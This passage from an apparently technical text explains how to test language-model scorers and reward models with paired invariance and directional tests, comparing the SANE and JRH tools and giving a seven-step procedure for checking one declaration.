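Each test in which the score should stay the same needs to be paired with a test in which it should change. The most informative pairing changes the same feature in both tests, but in a way that matters only in the second. For answer length, one test can add padding, and the other can add a missing explanation of about the same length.

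| Scorer | Padding added: score should not rise | Missing explanation added: score should rise |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everything the same score | Pass | Fail |
| Rewards every extra word | Fail | Pass |
| Penalizes every extra word | Pass | Fail |
| Rewards explanation only | Pass | Pass |

With the padding test alone, a developer could not tell the good scorer from one that had overcorrected. Sycophancy tests include correct cues for the same reason. Developers should also report the pass rates for invariance and directional tests separately, because a scorer that never changes its output passes 90% of a suite with nine invariance tests for every directional one.

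Which changes should affect a score depends on what the scorer is for. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) notes that formatting may be irrelevant to a judge of faithfulness, which checks a summary against its source, but relevant to a judge of professionalism. Adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but raise a score for coverage if the detail was missing. A fixed library of tests will therefore contain declarations about which changes should matter that are false for some scorers.

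Claude Opus 5 read the description of each of five language-model scorers and proposed suitable tests. One test for the toxicity scorer takes a neutral text and adds a remark that belittles a neighborhood group without using profanity. The toxicity score should not fall by more than a small tolerance. Before the tests were run, GPT-5.2 checked, by majority vote of three responses, whether each test suited the scorer, whether each generated text made the intended change, and whether the expected result applied to that text.

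The table compares these tests with JRH, an earlier tool that applied the same seven tests to all five scorers.

| Tests | SANE | JRH |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 133 | 35 |
| Suited to the scorer | 108 | 25 |
| Valid in most of the sampled cases | 77 | 21 |
| Found at least one fault | 31 | 10 |

Ten of the 35 fixed tests did not suit the scorer, so copying a reasonable invariance from one scorer to another is risky. JRH found no faults in the professionalism or toxicity scorers, while SANE found faults in all five scorers. But even among SANE's suitable tests, about 29% of the generated cases did not make the intended change.

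The number of faults is probably somewhat inflated, because a single violation in one run counts as a fault. The better evidence is for faithfulness. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 judge models by how many test cases they passed, and this ranking correlated at 0.852 with one based on human labels, compared with 0.100 for JRH. The panel's opinion about what should matter has no such check for the other four criteria, so its validity still needs testing.

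### A procedure for one declaration

A designer could test a single declaration, such as "padding should not raise the score of an answer", in this order:

1. Write down the feature, the changes it covers, what stays fixed, and the contexts in which the declaration should hold. State whether the claim is that the feature makes no difference or that it must not count for moral or legal reasons. In the latter case, the next four steps only measure what the rule costs and to whom.
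2. List the contexts in which the feature might matter after all, with help from people who know the task and people whom the system will affect.
3. Choose an equivalence margin for the average difference and the largest acceptable share of contexts in which the feature matters. Calculate the number of pairs needed for both before collecting any data.
4. Collect pairs at random from expected use and, separately, from each suspicious context. Assign the feature at random where possible, and have people judge the pairs without knowing its role. If the system learns from demonstrations, ask the demonstrators about the feature by name.
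5. If the declaration fails in some contexts, narrow it to the others or drop it. If the results are inconclusive, collect more data or keep the feature in the specification.
6. Write invariance tests for the declaration that remains, each with a directional partner. Have people check a sample of the altered inputs, since software often makes a different change from the one intended.
7. Run the tests on the reward model and again on the outputs of a policy optimized against it. Report the invariance and directional results separately for each context.

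None of these steps tests the invariance in contexts that are absent from the test data. If every cup in the 300 pairs was empty, a clean result supports a bound of 1% for trips with empty cups but no bound for trips with full ones. More pairs from the same source would tighten the bound, but it would still cover only empty cups. The metamorphic tests have the same gap because they alter inputs already collected. The designer can at least record which contexts the tests covered and treat the declaration as untested when the robot enters a new one.
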